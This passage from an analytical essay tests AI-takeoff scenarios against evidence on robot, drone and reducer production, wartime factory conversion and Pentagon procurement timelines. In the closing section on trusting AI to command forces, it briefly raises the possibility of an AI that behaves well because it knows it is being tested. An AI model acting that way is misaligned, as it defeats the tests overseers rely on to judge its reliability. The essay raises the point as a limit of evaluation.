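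The comparison makes more sense if the extra growth comes from inventions. Binder assumes no new technology in his main estimate, so the leader just gets more of the same machines. Twice as many drones of the same design would be an advantage in a long war, but they wouldn't stop a nuclear missile. The *AI 2027* author who debated Davidson relied on invention, and estimated that a six-month lead at a hundred times the normal pace would be worth 50 years of military progress. If industry doubled once a year instead of once every 30 years, its pace would be 30 times normal, and a six-month lead would be worth about 15 years.

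## What production records say about these speeds

Forethought and Binder calculate that an economy run by robots could double about once a year, but nobody has built one. Factories run by people provide much better evidence of how fast output can grow, and Epoch AI's study of robot production, by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière, collects a good deal of it. Denain and Rivière suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual jobs, making demand nearly unlimited, and estimate how fast ordinary engineers, managers and workers could meet it. They leave out superintelligent managers and, largely, robots that build robots, so their estimates are a baseline for comparison with the scenarios.

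### How many robots the world makes

Epoch AI's estimates of output and doubling time are in the first two columns of figures. The last two columns project them forward.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Yearly output in 2031 at that pace | Total made by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 66 million | 87 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 12 million | 21 million |
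| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | 0.9 million | 12 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 73 million | 330 million |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 110 million | 600 million |

Epoch AI's own extrapolation for 2031 is 75 million humanoids, 24 million four-legged robots, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. The figures for drones and wheeled robots make sense only as the total number ever made. Reading them as annual output overstates production by a factor of four to six. For humanoids the difference is small, because at the extrapolated growth rate three-quarters of all humanoids ever made would be less than a year old.

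The average doubling time across the five types of robot is about three years, but that describes none of them well. Without robotic arms, the average would be under two years. Weighting the types by number also gives about three years, but two-thirds of the robots are wheeled, and most of those are vacuum cleaners.

Denain and Rivière trust the trend for four-legged robots more than the one for humanoids. Customers buy four-legged robots for inspection and security work, and Chinese makers have cut the entry price to about $1,600. Most humanoids still can't do much useful work, so buyers want them mainly for research and marketing.

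Humanoid robot output has kept growing rapidly in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Over 60 percent were for entertainment, research or collecting training data, and only 18 percent, about 4,000, went to factories and warehouses.

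Other counts for the same six months differ. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100, while Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) gives market researcher IDC's figure of nearly 25,000. 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) cites the head of a Chinese industry body, who put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000. The highest count is about twice the lowest, but when output doubles every six months, a twofold error shifts a forecast by only half a year.

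DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 5,300 a month, so reaching a million a month would take about seven and a half doublings. If production doubled every six months, it would reach that rate in the spring of 2030. To reach it by the end of 2028, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*, production would have to double a little faster than every four months from now on.

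Market researchers expect much slower growth. IDC (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 humanoid robots in 2030, or about 43,000 a month. Forecasts like this don't assume a sudden leap in what robots can do, so they are a poor test of a scenario that assumes one.

### Chinese and American output

*Industrial Production Operation in December 2025*, from the National Bureau of Statistics of China, puts the country's output of industrial robots at 773,074 in 2025, up 28 percent. Output rose another 32.3 percent in the first ten months of 2026, according to *10月份中国工业机器人产量同比增长26%* (王, 2026). At that rate, annual output doubles every two and a half years and passes a million in 2026.

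Those totals are hard to compare with figures from other sources. The International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) reports that factories worldwide installed a little over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, fewer than China says it made. The federation and China must define an industrial robot differently, so the growth rates are safer to use than the totals.

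American factories installed 38,000 industrial robots in 2025, including imports, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). The federation estimates that China installed about ten times as many, the top of the range Dean now gives for China's advantage in robots. The gap in humanoids is wider. AgiBot and Unitree, the two largest Chinese makers, each shipped more than 5,000 in 2025, while Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most, according to estimates in Fortune (2026).

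If superintelligence arrived soon, an American AI leader would start with car plants, engineers and money but almost no humanoid robot industry. It would be trying to catch up with a rival that already had the suppliers.

### A million a month of what?

*AI 2027* also counts vehicles and factory equipment as robots, so its figure of a million robots a month can look impossible or easy, depending on the mix of machines. Each row in the table adds another kind of machine to those in the rows above.

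| What counts as a robot | Output per month in 2025 | A million a month would be |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1,300 | 750 times as many |
| Four-legged robots and robotic arms | 56,000 | 18 times as many |
| Drones | 1.4 million | Already passed |
| Wheeled robots | 4.1 million | Already passed |
| Motor vehicles made in China | 7 million | Already passed |

China alone made 18.6 million service robots in 2025 by its own official count, or more than 1.5 million a month, but this output isn't generally thought to have given it a decisive military advantage.

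If the zones in *AI 2027* made 700,000 self-driving vehicles, 250,000 factory robots and 50,000 humanoids a month, the vehicles would amount to less than a quarter of China's current monthly car output, though they would need sensors and computers that most cars lack. Humanoid production would be about nine times the current world rate. The factory robots would be the hardest part, at five times the current world installation rate. A wartime government could plausibly reach these rates in a year or two, even without superintelligence.

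A million small drones a month would be easier still. Ukraine's workshops started with improvised assembly and no purpose-built factories, and grew to make more than two million first-person-view attack drones a year. Epoch AI thinks the world could make 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 without serious limits, though a billion a year would require far more propellers. Chinese output of civilian drones grew 37.3 percent in 2025, Huanqiu reports, with no emergency driving the growth.

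If the million are all humanoids, however, they need parts that hardly anyone makes in such numbers.

### Gearboxes and floor space

A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, which are gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The low-to-medium-priced design that Denain and Rivière use needs six planetary reducers for joints such as the thighs and four cycloidal reducers for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about three million planetary reducers and two million cycloidal reducers each year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids, which is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025.

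Even that assumes robot makers could buy the entire supply, leaving nothing for other machines. A million humanoids a month is 12 million a year, 24 times the limit. Other parts would run short too.

| Part | Humanoids a year from today's whole supply | Growth needed for a million a month |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24 times |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1 million | 12 times |
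| Torque sensors and precise position encoders | 1.25 million | About 10 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 8 times |
| Ball screws and lead screws | 2.5 million | 5 times |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 3 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | Nearly 3 times |

Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are plentiful. The figures for the scarce parts are probably too low, because manufacturers publish little about their output.

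Better hands would make the reducer shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers followed it, each robot might need three times as many reducers. But designers who knew reducers were scarce would use fewer. The Chinese company Galbot already sells a two-armed robot for heavy loads that runs on wheels, so it needs no knees or ankles. Good software can also make a simple gripper work precisely. Superintelligence would probably help more by designing around the scarce parts than by getting suppliers to make them faster.

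Those companies can expand, because reducers need accuracy to a few thousandths of a millimetre but not the clean rooms or atomic precision of chipmaking. Epoch AI expects output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and thinks a 10- to 30-fold rise by 2030 is plausible if demand surges. CGTN (2026) reports that Chinese production of robot reducers rose 73.3 percent in the first four months of 2026 from a year earlier. At that pace, a 24-fold increase would still take nearly six years.

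Factory space raises a different problem for *AI 2027*. Agility Robotics aims to make 10,000 humanoid robots a year at RoboFab, its 70,000-square-foot factory. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach about 60 percent of that target, or 0.09 robots per square foot a year. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, so a humanoid needs roughly as much factory space as a car.

Measured by factory space, a tenth of the American car industry could make about 90,000 humanoids a month, close to the scenario's first figure of 100,000. Making a million a month would take slightly more space than the entire industry has. Measured by weight, the same tenth could make up to two million a month, more than 20 times as many. I know of no good reason to prefer either method outright.

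The weight method doesn't account for how many more motors and joints a humanoid has per kilogram. The floor-space method is based on a target for a small plant that currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, and a better layout could fit in far more.

The choice matters even more for Todd, who argues from material throughput that converted car plants and other factories could make a billion robots a year within five years. At the 0.09 robots per square foot that Denain and Rivière assume, that output would need about 12 times the floor space of all the world's car plants. One of Todd's readers points out that not every car plant would convert, since people would still want cars.

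Finding workers is a smaller obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that producing ten million humanoids a year would take 40,000 construction workers and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the factories. At RoboFab's planned staffing of 500 people for 70,000 square feet, the factories would need nearly 800,000. Even 800,000 would be manageable for a country where AI has just displaced millions of office workers.

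### Growth in past emergencies

Denain and Rivière also look at how much faster production grew when a war suddenly raised demand. The last column converts their growth rates into doubling times.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 5½ months |
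| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65 times | 5½ months |
| First-person-view drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | None | 1.7 times | 16 months |

In the cases they consider most comparable, the emergency multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They apply this range to a demand shock at the end of 2027, by which time they assume humanoid robot output has reached 200,000 a year and its growth has slowed to a doubling every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year. The shock would raise growth to between 3.5- and 5.5-fold a year, and output would reach roughly 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

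Their estimate falls when they account for factories and parts, because building capacity would take up much of 2028. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

A million a month falls between the last two figures, so human managers might reach that rate in about three years with some luck. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, it takes one year from superintelligence. That is a threefold speed-up, less than the fivefold one AI Futures Project assumes. In the slowdown ending, it takes only four or five months.

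This comparison may make the scenario look more plausible than it is, because it assumes that an emergency multiplies an industry's existing growth rate. An emergency might instead push every industry towards the same maximum rate. Humanoid output already quadruples every year, almost as fast as American tank production grew in the war. If fourfold or fivefold annual growth is close to the maximum, a demand shock would keep humanoid output growing at its present rate for longer but wouldn't speed it up much.

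### How American car plants went to war

Official American production figures show how uneven wartime growth was.

| Year | Military aircraft | Growth | Tanks | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,000 | | 330 | |
| 1941 | 19,400 | 3.2 times | 4,050 | 12 times |
| 1942 | 47,800 | 2.5 times | 25,000 | 6 times |
| 1943 | 85,900 | 1.8 times | 29,500 | 1.2 times |
| 1944 | 96,300 | 1.1 times | 17,600 | Fell by 40 percent |

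Tank output grew an average of 4.5-fold a year from 1940 to 1943, but nearly all of that growth came in the first two years, from a tiny base. The later slowdown was partly deliberate. The Army cut its tank orders once it had enough. Aircraft makers moved to heavy bombers, so the total weight of aircraft produced kept rising much faster than the number.

The United States had been preparing for war production for well over a year when car companies stopped making civilian cars in February 1942, which is where popular accounts often start. French and British orders had already paid for bigger aircraft and engine plants. In May 1940 Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year, and that August the government set up the Defense Plant Corporation, which paid for factories that private firms then ran. Packard agreed in September 1940 to build Rolls-Royce aircraft engines.

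Many of the most famous plants were also new. Chrysler won its tank contract in August 1940, built a factory on farmland outside Detroit, and delivered its first tank in April 1941, before the building was finished. The Army switched the order to a different tank within weeks of signing and was still designing that tank during construction. By December 1942 the plant was making nearly 900 tanks a month.

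Chrysler took 28 months to go from contract to peak output, less than the three years at Willow Run that AI Futures Project starts from. At five times Chrysler's speed, the same work would take under six months. Chrysler's example also shows that design, construction and tooling can overlap, which is stronger evidence for fast production than any comparison between industrialists.

General Motors is a better example of true conversion. In January 1942 it formed Eastern Aircraft from five of its plants to build Grumman's naval fighters and torpedo bombers. Grumman sent complete aircraft held together with removable screws, so that workers could take them apart and see how the parts fitted. The first fighter flew about eight months after Eastern was formed, but Eastern delivered at most a few dozen planes by the end of 1942. By 1945 it had made more than 13,000.

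Eastern was copying aircraft that already worked, but the factories in *AI 2027* have to switch to robots that nobody has built before. They also have to reach full production in less time than Eastern took to fly its first plane.

In December 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther proposed a conversion that fast, arguing that idle capacity in car plants could produce 500 fighters a day within six months. The government never tried his plan, so nobody knows how close it would have come to that rate. At its peak in March 1944, the whole American aircraft industry made about 300 planes a day, though many were heavy bombers, which took far more work than fighters.

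### Ventilators and modern car plants

In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, General Motors and the small manufacturer Ventec announced a partnership to build ventilators at a GM electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. They shipped the first machines in mid-April and finished an order for 30,000 by the end of August. Ford, working with GE, promised 50,000 by early July but finished them in late August.

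This speed supports the claim that a large company with skilled purchasing staff can set up a supply chain in weeks. But both companies used existing designs, and workers can assemble a ventilator by hand at a bench, so there was little heavy machinery to replace. Small drones resemble ventilators much more than humanoids do, so this precedent applies best to the weapons that are already easiest to make.

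Car plants take longer. Epoch AI estimates that fully converting an American assembly plant takes six to ten months, and cites eight to ten months for Ford's Louisville plant, which is switching from petrol to electric vehicles. Building a new factory takes at least two years in most Western countries, but in China it usually takes 10 to 12 months and can take as little as six. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial cars in eight months. Because China can build a new plant almost as quickly as it can convert an old one, it gains little from retooling.

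Tesla has planned a more direct test of the scenario's idea. According to Shimabukuro (2026), it stopped making the Model S and Model X in Fremont, California, in May 2026 and scheduled humanoid production to start there in late July or August. Musk called the four-month changeover "an insanely fast speed" but wouldn't commit to a production volume. His caution makes sense, because the date a line produces its first robot is a poor guide to when it will reach full output.

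### Which delays better managers could shorten

Superintelligent managers should be very good at solving some of the problems that arose in the war. Ford had to adapt another company's bomber drawings for mass production while the Air Forces kept changing the design. Workers quit because there was nowhere nearby to live. Across the economy, firms hoarded scarce materials and stood idle waiting for others, and the economic historian Alexander Field argues that manufacturing productivity fell as a result. A planner that knew what every factory had in stock could have prevented much of the hoarding and waiting. It could also have trained workers faster and ordered tools before the building was ready.

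Machine tools are a harder problem because factories need them to make almost everything else, including more machine tools. American output of them rose from about $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942, under extreme pressure and with government priority. Output therefore doubled every 13 months, much slower than for tanks and close to the one-year doubling time that Forethought estimates for a robot economy. Better scheduling can get more hours out of existing tools, but that is a one-time gain, and further growth requires building more tools.

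Reducer production has the same problem on a smaller scale. Making 24 times as many reducers would take many more gear-cutting and grinding machines, whose makers would have to expand first. At the growth rate of wartime synthetic rubber, the fastest in Epoch AI's table, reducer output would take about two years to rise 24-fold. Superintelligence would have to increase output about five times as fast to do it in five months.

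Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into a large industry because the chemical plants it needed didn't exist. New supplies of metals and magnets would also require new plants. In the meantime, a government could take materials from civilian users, as governments did in the Second World War, and that may be enough for the first million robots.

Some physical processes are hard to speed up. Ordinary concrete needs about four weeks to reach its rated strength, though builders can pay for mixes that get there in days. Hardening a steel gear can take many hours in a furnace, and adding furnaces lets a factory harden more gears at once but doesn't shorten the time each one needs. These delays add weeks rather than years to a schedule, but they matter a lot if the whole conversion is supposed to take four months.

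Endurance testing is harder to compress. If a robot should run for 6,000 hours before its joints wear out, testing one around the clock takes more than eight months. Engineers can test a thousand robots at once and overload them to make them fail sooner, and superintelligence might predict many failures from simulation. But a very large production run would then depend on those predictions being right. At a million robots a month, a gearbox defect that takes three months to appear would already be in three million robots.

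The United States took this kind of risk with the B-29 bomber by putting it into mass production before the design was ready. By early 1944 the factories had turned out nearly a hundred, but fewer than 20 were fit to fly. Mechanics spent that spring rebuilding the rest, often outdoors in the Kansas snow.

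## From factory output to usable military force

Production figures for the B-29 included aircraft that weren't fit to fly. Before a new weapon adds to a country's strength, the country has to test and buy it, train units to use it, supply them with spare parts, and decide how much command to leave to AI. The scenarios cover these steps briefly. In *AI 2027*, the main obstacle is the generals' discomfort with autonomous weapons, which they soon overcome.

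### Eleven years to a first working unit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, tracks how long weapons programmes take to reach initial operational capability. A programme usually reaches this point when some units have the new system and can operate and maintain it. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the 43 major programmes that have done so took an average of 11 years from their official start. Another 17 are expected to take nearly 12 and a half years on average. Six more have no new date, mostly because of long delays, so the average will probably rise.

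Some programmes fail altogether. The Army spent more than seven years developing the M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle with a large gun, before cancelling it. The Navy cut its order for a new class of frigate from 20 ships to two because the design kept changing. The Air Force's head of acquisition recommended abandoning a control system for GPS satellites that had taken 13 years and more than $7 billion.

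These are among America's most expensive weapons, developed in peacetime, so they are a poor guide to how long a small drone would take in a war. Much of the 11 years also goes on developing new technology, which AI should speed up. If superintelligence made the whole process five times as fast, the speed-up AI Futures Project assumes for converting factories, 11 years would become 26 months. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, America's first robot army appears about a month after superintelligence.

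The Pentagon's existing fast track is supposed to take five years. Of the 40 programmes that joined it from 2018 to 2025, 18 started with technologies that weren't ready, and GAO found that some programmes finished it without producing anything troops could use. Cutting procedure doesn't help much if engineers still have to make the technology work. Superintelligence could do a lot of that engineering in simulation, but few programmes have digital twins, virtual models detailed enough to make simulated tests trustworthy. An AI could build those models quickly once it had enough measurements from real equipment.

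### Cheap drones on a deadline

Replicator is a fairer test of speed. The Pentagon announced it in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, partly to offset China's advantage in numbers. It chose several products that companies had already developed, such as the Switchblade 600 attack drone. By the deadline the armed forces had only hundreds, according to a former defence official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number is secret.

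Replicator's small budget was part of the problem. The Pentagon requested $500 million for it in fiscal 2025. *The Dawn of the Drone Wars* (Seck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has requested $53.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about a hundred times as much, to buy drones and expand their production. Replicator therefore shows what a small programme can do inside a slow institution, rather than the most that America could manage.

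A newer programme, Drone Dominance, has more money and a simpler product. It originally planned to buy over 300,000 small attack drones in two years, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (2025). In Senate testimony, West (2026) gave a lower target of over 200,000 by January 2028. Soldiers fly the competing drones in a series of trials, and the companies that do best get orders. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in March 2026 an official promised the first winners would deliver 30,000 drones within five months.

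By 25 August the programme's tracker listed orders for only 22,320 drones. The 11 companies had delivered 13,440 of them, and only three companies had finished. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) attributes the delays to a shortage of motors, batteries, sensors and chips that comply with American law, which bars the military from using the cheap Chinese parts that Ukraine and Russia rely on. At the rate of a million robots a month in *AI 2027*, factories would produce 22,320 robots in about 16 hours.

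Drone production was running late, but by September it had still overtaken training. The Army had enough attack drones for every squad but too few soldiers who could fly them, according to the director of its part of the programme, quoted in Halldale's *US Army Drone Supply Outpaces Its Trained Operators*. The hardest part was flying while an enemy jammed the signals.

Keeping the drones working is another problem. Small Wars Journal reports that units have bought many different models, each with its own parts, and that the Army's supply system doesn't require a stock of spares. Faster innovation would make this worse, because every new design needs new parts and instructions while older designs are still in service.

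The same programme also provides evidence that weapons can improve quickly. In the first trials, only 24 percent of the drones flew 10 kilometres. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that in the second trials, about six months later, all 11 models that soldiers tested at long range reached 15 kilometres. Part of the improvement may come from testing only suitable models at that distance. Still, six months is very short by the standards of the programmes GAO reviews.

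Bigger machines take longer to field. The Air Force hopes to have 500 of its first drones designed to fight alongside piloted fighters by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). Totals for smaller equipment can mislead because they may combine different kinds of systems. The Pentagon has sent more than 25,000 systems to its forces in the Middle East this year, of which over 24,000 are defences against drones and about 1,300 are attack drones, according to The Express Tribune's *Pentagon delivers 'massive surge' of drones, counter-drone tech to US forces* (2026).

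### A century of sensing in ten years

Slow weapons procurement does more damage when science speeds up. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), illustrates this with the Columbia class, twelve submarines that will carry American nuclear missiles. If AI made undersea sensing progress ten times as fast from 2030, the field would advance by a century by 2040, reaching the level otherwise expected in 2130. The twelfth submarine wouldn't yet have gone on its first deployment, but undersea sensing would already be fifty years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of the submarine's life. This implies that planners expect it to retire in about 2080.

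Pruet, Anna Makanju, Jonathan Reiber and Josh Achiam offer this as an illustration and avoid predicting dates. The example has some technical basis. Superconducting sensors can detect the faint magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes, but they must be kept extremely cold. Researchers are using AI to look for materials that would work at higher temperatures, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

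A breakthrough would make old forces obsolete sooner, but it wouldn't get new ones into service any faster. To find submarines across an ocean, a country would have to build many sensors, mount them on drones or ships, and learn to tell a submarine from a wreck or a whale. If this took 11 years, submarines could stay hidden long after scientists knew how to find them.

Equipment also ages while a country is waiting for it. If engineers fix a design at the start of a programme, then measured in years of ordinary progress, the finished weapon is behind the leading science by

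(AI lag + time to field) × speed-up in science.

If science is moving ten times as fast as usual, a country that leads in AI but takes 11 years to field a weapon gets equipment that is 110 years behind, measured at the usual pace of progress. A rival that is a year behind in AI but takes only two years to field a weapon gets equipment that is 30 years behind, so the rival is better equipped. A six-month lead in AI gives a country newer weapons only if it takes less than six months longer than its rival to field them.

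Software updates would narrow the gap, since a drone with old motors can still run new AI. A submarine's hull and propulsion are much harder to update.

The submarine example also shows that the leader has a lot to lose. America, Britain, France and Russia all depend on missile submarines for deterrence, while China has only about six. If American AI led to a cheap way of finding submarines and China copied it, America could end up less secure.

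Delays in fielding weapons can make a crisis less dangerous. Pruet and colleagues argue that a country has less reason to strike first if it thinks it has time to respond to its rival's advances. An eleven-year delay would give it plenty of time. But that country has to know that the weapons are years away, and research inside a data centre may be almost invisible from outside. A government that can't tell whether its opponent has a few sensors or a working network may assume the worst.

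### Ferguson on rigid buyers and commercial factories

Charles Ferguson, a film-maker and former software entrepreneur, argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) that America is badly placed to turn AI into military power. He describes the American and European defence establishments as rigid and slow. They depend on expensive ships, aircraft and tanks with human crews. A single missile can cost millions of dollars, and contractors make only hundreds or thousands of each type a year.

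He thinks the advantage has moved to countries with high-volume commercial industries, above all China, which is far ahead in drones, batteries and robots. A country that makes millions of phones and camera drones has the suppliers for cheap weapons. By his figures, Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, so it would use up the entire first Drone Dominance order in a day or two. He expects Chinese manufacturers to produce 8 to 15 million drones this year.

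The parts shortage in Drone Dominance fits his argument well. American companies can assemble the drones but lack suppliers the law allows them to use.

The drone totals overstate China's advantage, though. They presumably include many camera drones, and a drone that can fly 15 kilometres is useful on a Ukrainian battlefield but can't cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. The Congressional Research Service also questions whether Replicator's drones have enough range for the Pacific. Longer-range weapons cost more and have less in common with consumer products.

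Ferguson's evidence about China also concerns its factories and AI companies much more than its armed forces. He says four things will determine military power: factories, AI, data for training it, and the ability to deploy drones and AI despite resistance from entrenched interests. China hasn't fought a war since 1979, which he counts as a weakness because its military AI has little combat data to learn from. Its commanders also lack combat experience. So even if China can build weapons much faster than America, it may still take years to learn how to use them.

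### Narayanan and Kapoor on the pace of adoption

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a more general case for slow conversion. The paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that inventing AI methods, developing products from them and adopting those products happen at different speeds. AI can therefore improve very quickly while its economic and social effects take decades, as happened with electricity.

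Kapoor and Narayanan restated the argument with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will do more to set the pace of its effects. They criticise both people who assume superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who find an obstacle and stop there. If clinical trials hold up new medicines, for example, the next question is whether researchers could run trials faster.

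Drone Dominance follows their pattern. The designs improved within months, while the Army was still working out how to train its squads. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it. He compares offering AI to an institution that can't assimilate it to serving a feast to someone whose "jaw is wired shut".

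The estimate of decades is less useful for judging the scenarios because Narayanan and Kapoor weren't estimating how long adoption would take if *AI 2027* were right about the software. They reject a fast takeoff, and in 2025 they called superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they also wrote that a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* is hard to find. The newer essay is more helpful here because readers can use it to go through the obstacles and see which ones could change.

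### What war, fear and AI managers would change

People who expect fast conversion can reply that these records come mostly from institutions under little time pressure. In Ukraine, where the pressure is high, drone makers work directly with units at the front, and Ferguson reports that they bring out new versions within weeks. A government that feared defeat could skip competitive tenders, accept unreliable weapons and train soldiers on equipment that was still changing.

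AI could remove other delays. Superintelligent managers could write contracts in minutes, study every test result and give each soldier a personal tutor. Robots that fly or walk by themselves would solve much of the Army's present problem because they don't need pilots.

How quickly robots could become a usable force depends on how many people have to supervise them. Suppose the Pentagon received 250,000 robots a month. With one supervisor for every ten robots, it would need 25,000 new supervisors a month, about twice as many people as the American armed forces recruit for active duty in that time. With one for every hundred, it would need only 2,500, who would be easy to find. Fielding the robots quickly would therefore require trusting them to do most of their work unsupervised.

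| Step | What urgency and AI could remove | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Waiting for results; many early prototypes | Wear, bad weather, jamming and unknown enemy defences |
| Buying | Tenders, paperwork and slow approvals | Political agreement on money; scarce parts |
| Training | Most pilots and much classroom teaching | Exercises in which whole units learn to work with the machines |
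| Supply | Poor records and badly timed orders | Making spares and moving them to a distant front |
| Command | Slow human decisions | Gathering evidence that the AI is reliable and loyal |

Several of these steps can happen at once. Units can train on early versions of a weapon while factories prepare to make later ones, and AI can learn from both. For simple drones, the remaining delays might add up to months. An army can also learn by using the drones, because losing a few hundred faulty ones doesn't matter very much.

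Ukraine's speed depends on that kind of learning. Its engineers know which drones work because Russia tries to jam or shoot them down every day. A country at peace can't get the same information, however good its AI is. It can simulate thousands of guesses about the defences an enemy has kept secret, but it won't know which is right until the fighting starts.

It is similarly hard to show that AI can be trusted to command. Ferguson argues that no human organisation could direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, so commanders of very large drone forces would have little choice but to let AI do it. But showing that a system rarely fails takes many tests. If it passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. In the second Drone Dominance trials, soldiers flew 1,858 missions with 23 kinds of drone, an average of about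 81 missions per kind. Even if one kind flew 81 missions without a failure, that would only show that it fails less than about 4 percent of the time.

That is good enough for a drone that costs a few thousand dollars. For an AI that commands an army, a government might want a failure rate below one in 10,000. Showing that would take 30,000 tests without a failure. Simulators could run that many in a day, but the tests wouldn't be independent if they all used the same mistaken assumptions about the enemy. They also wouldn't reveal an AI that behaved well because it knew it was being tested.

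The weapons that could cancel a nuclear deterrent are the hardest to prove will work. America could send undersea drones to follow its own submarines for months and would learn a great deal about batteries, noise and navigation. It could also follow Chinese submarines, though China might notice. But it could never rehearse destroying all of them at once, and China might change its tactics the week before an attack.
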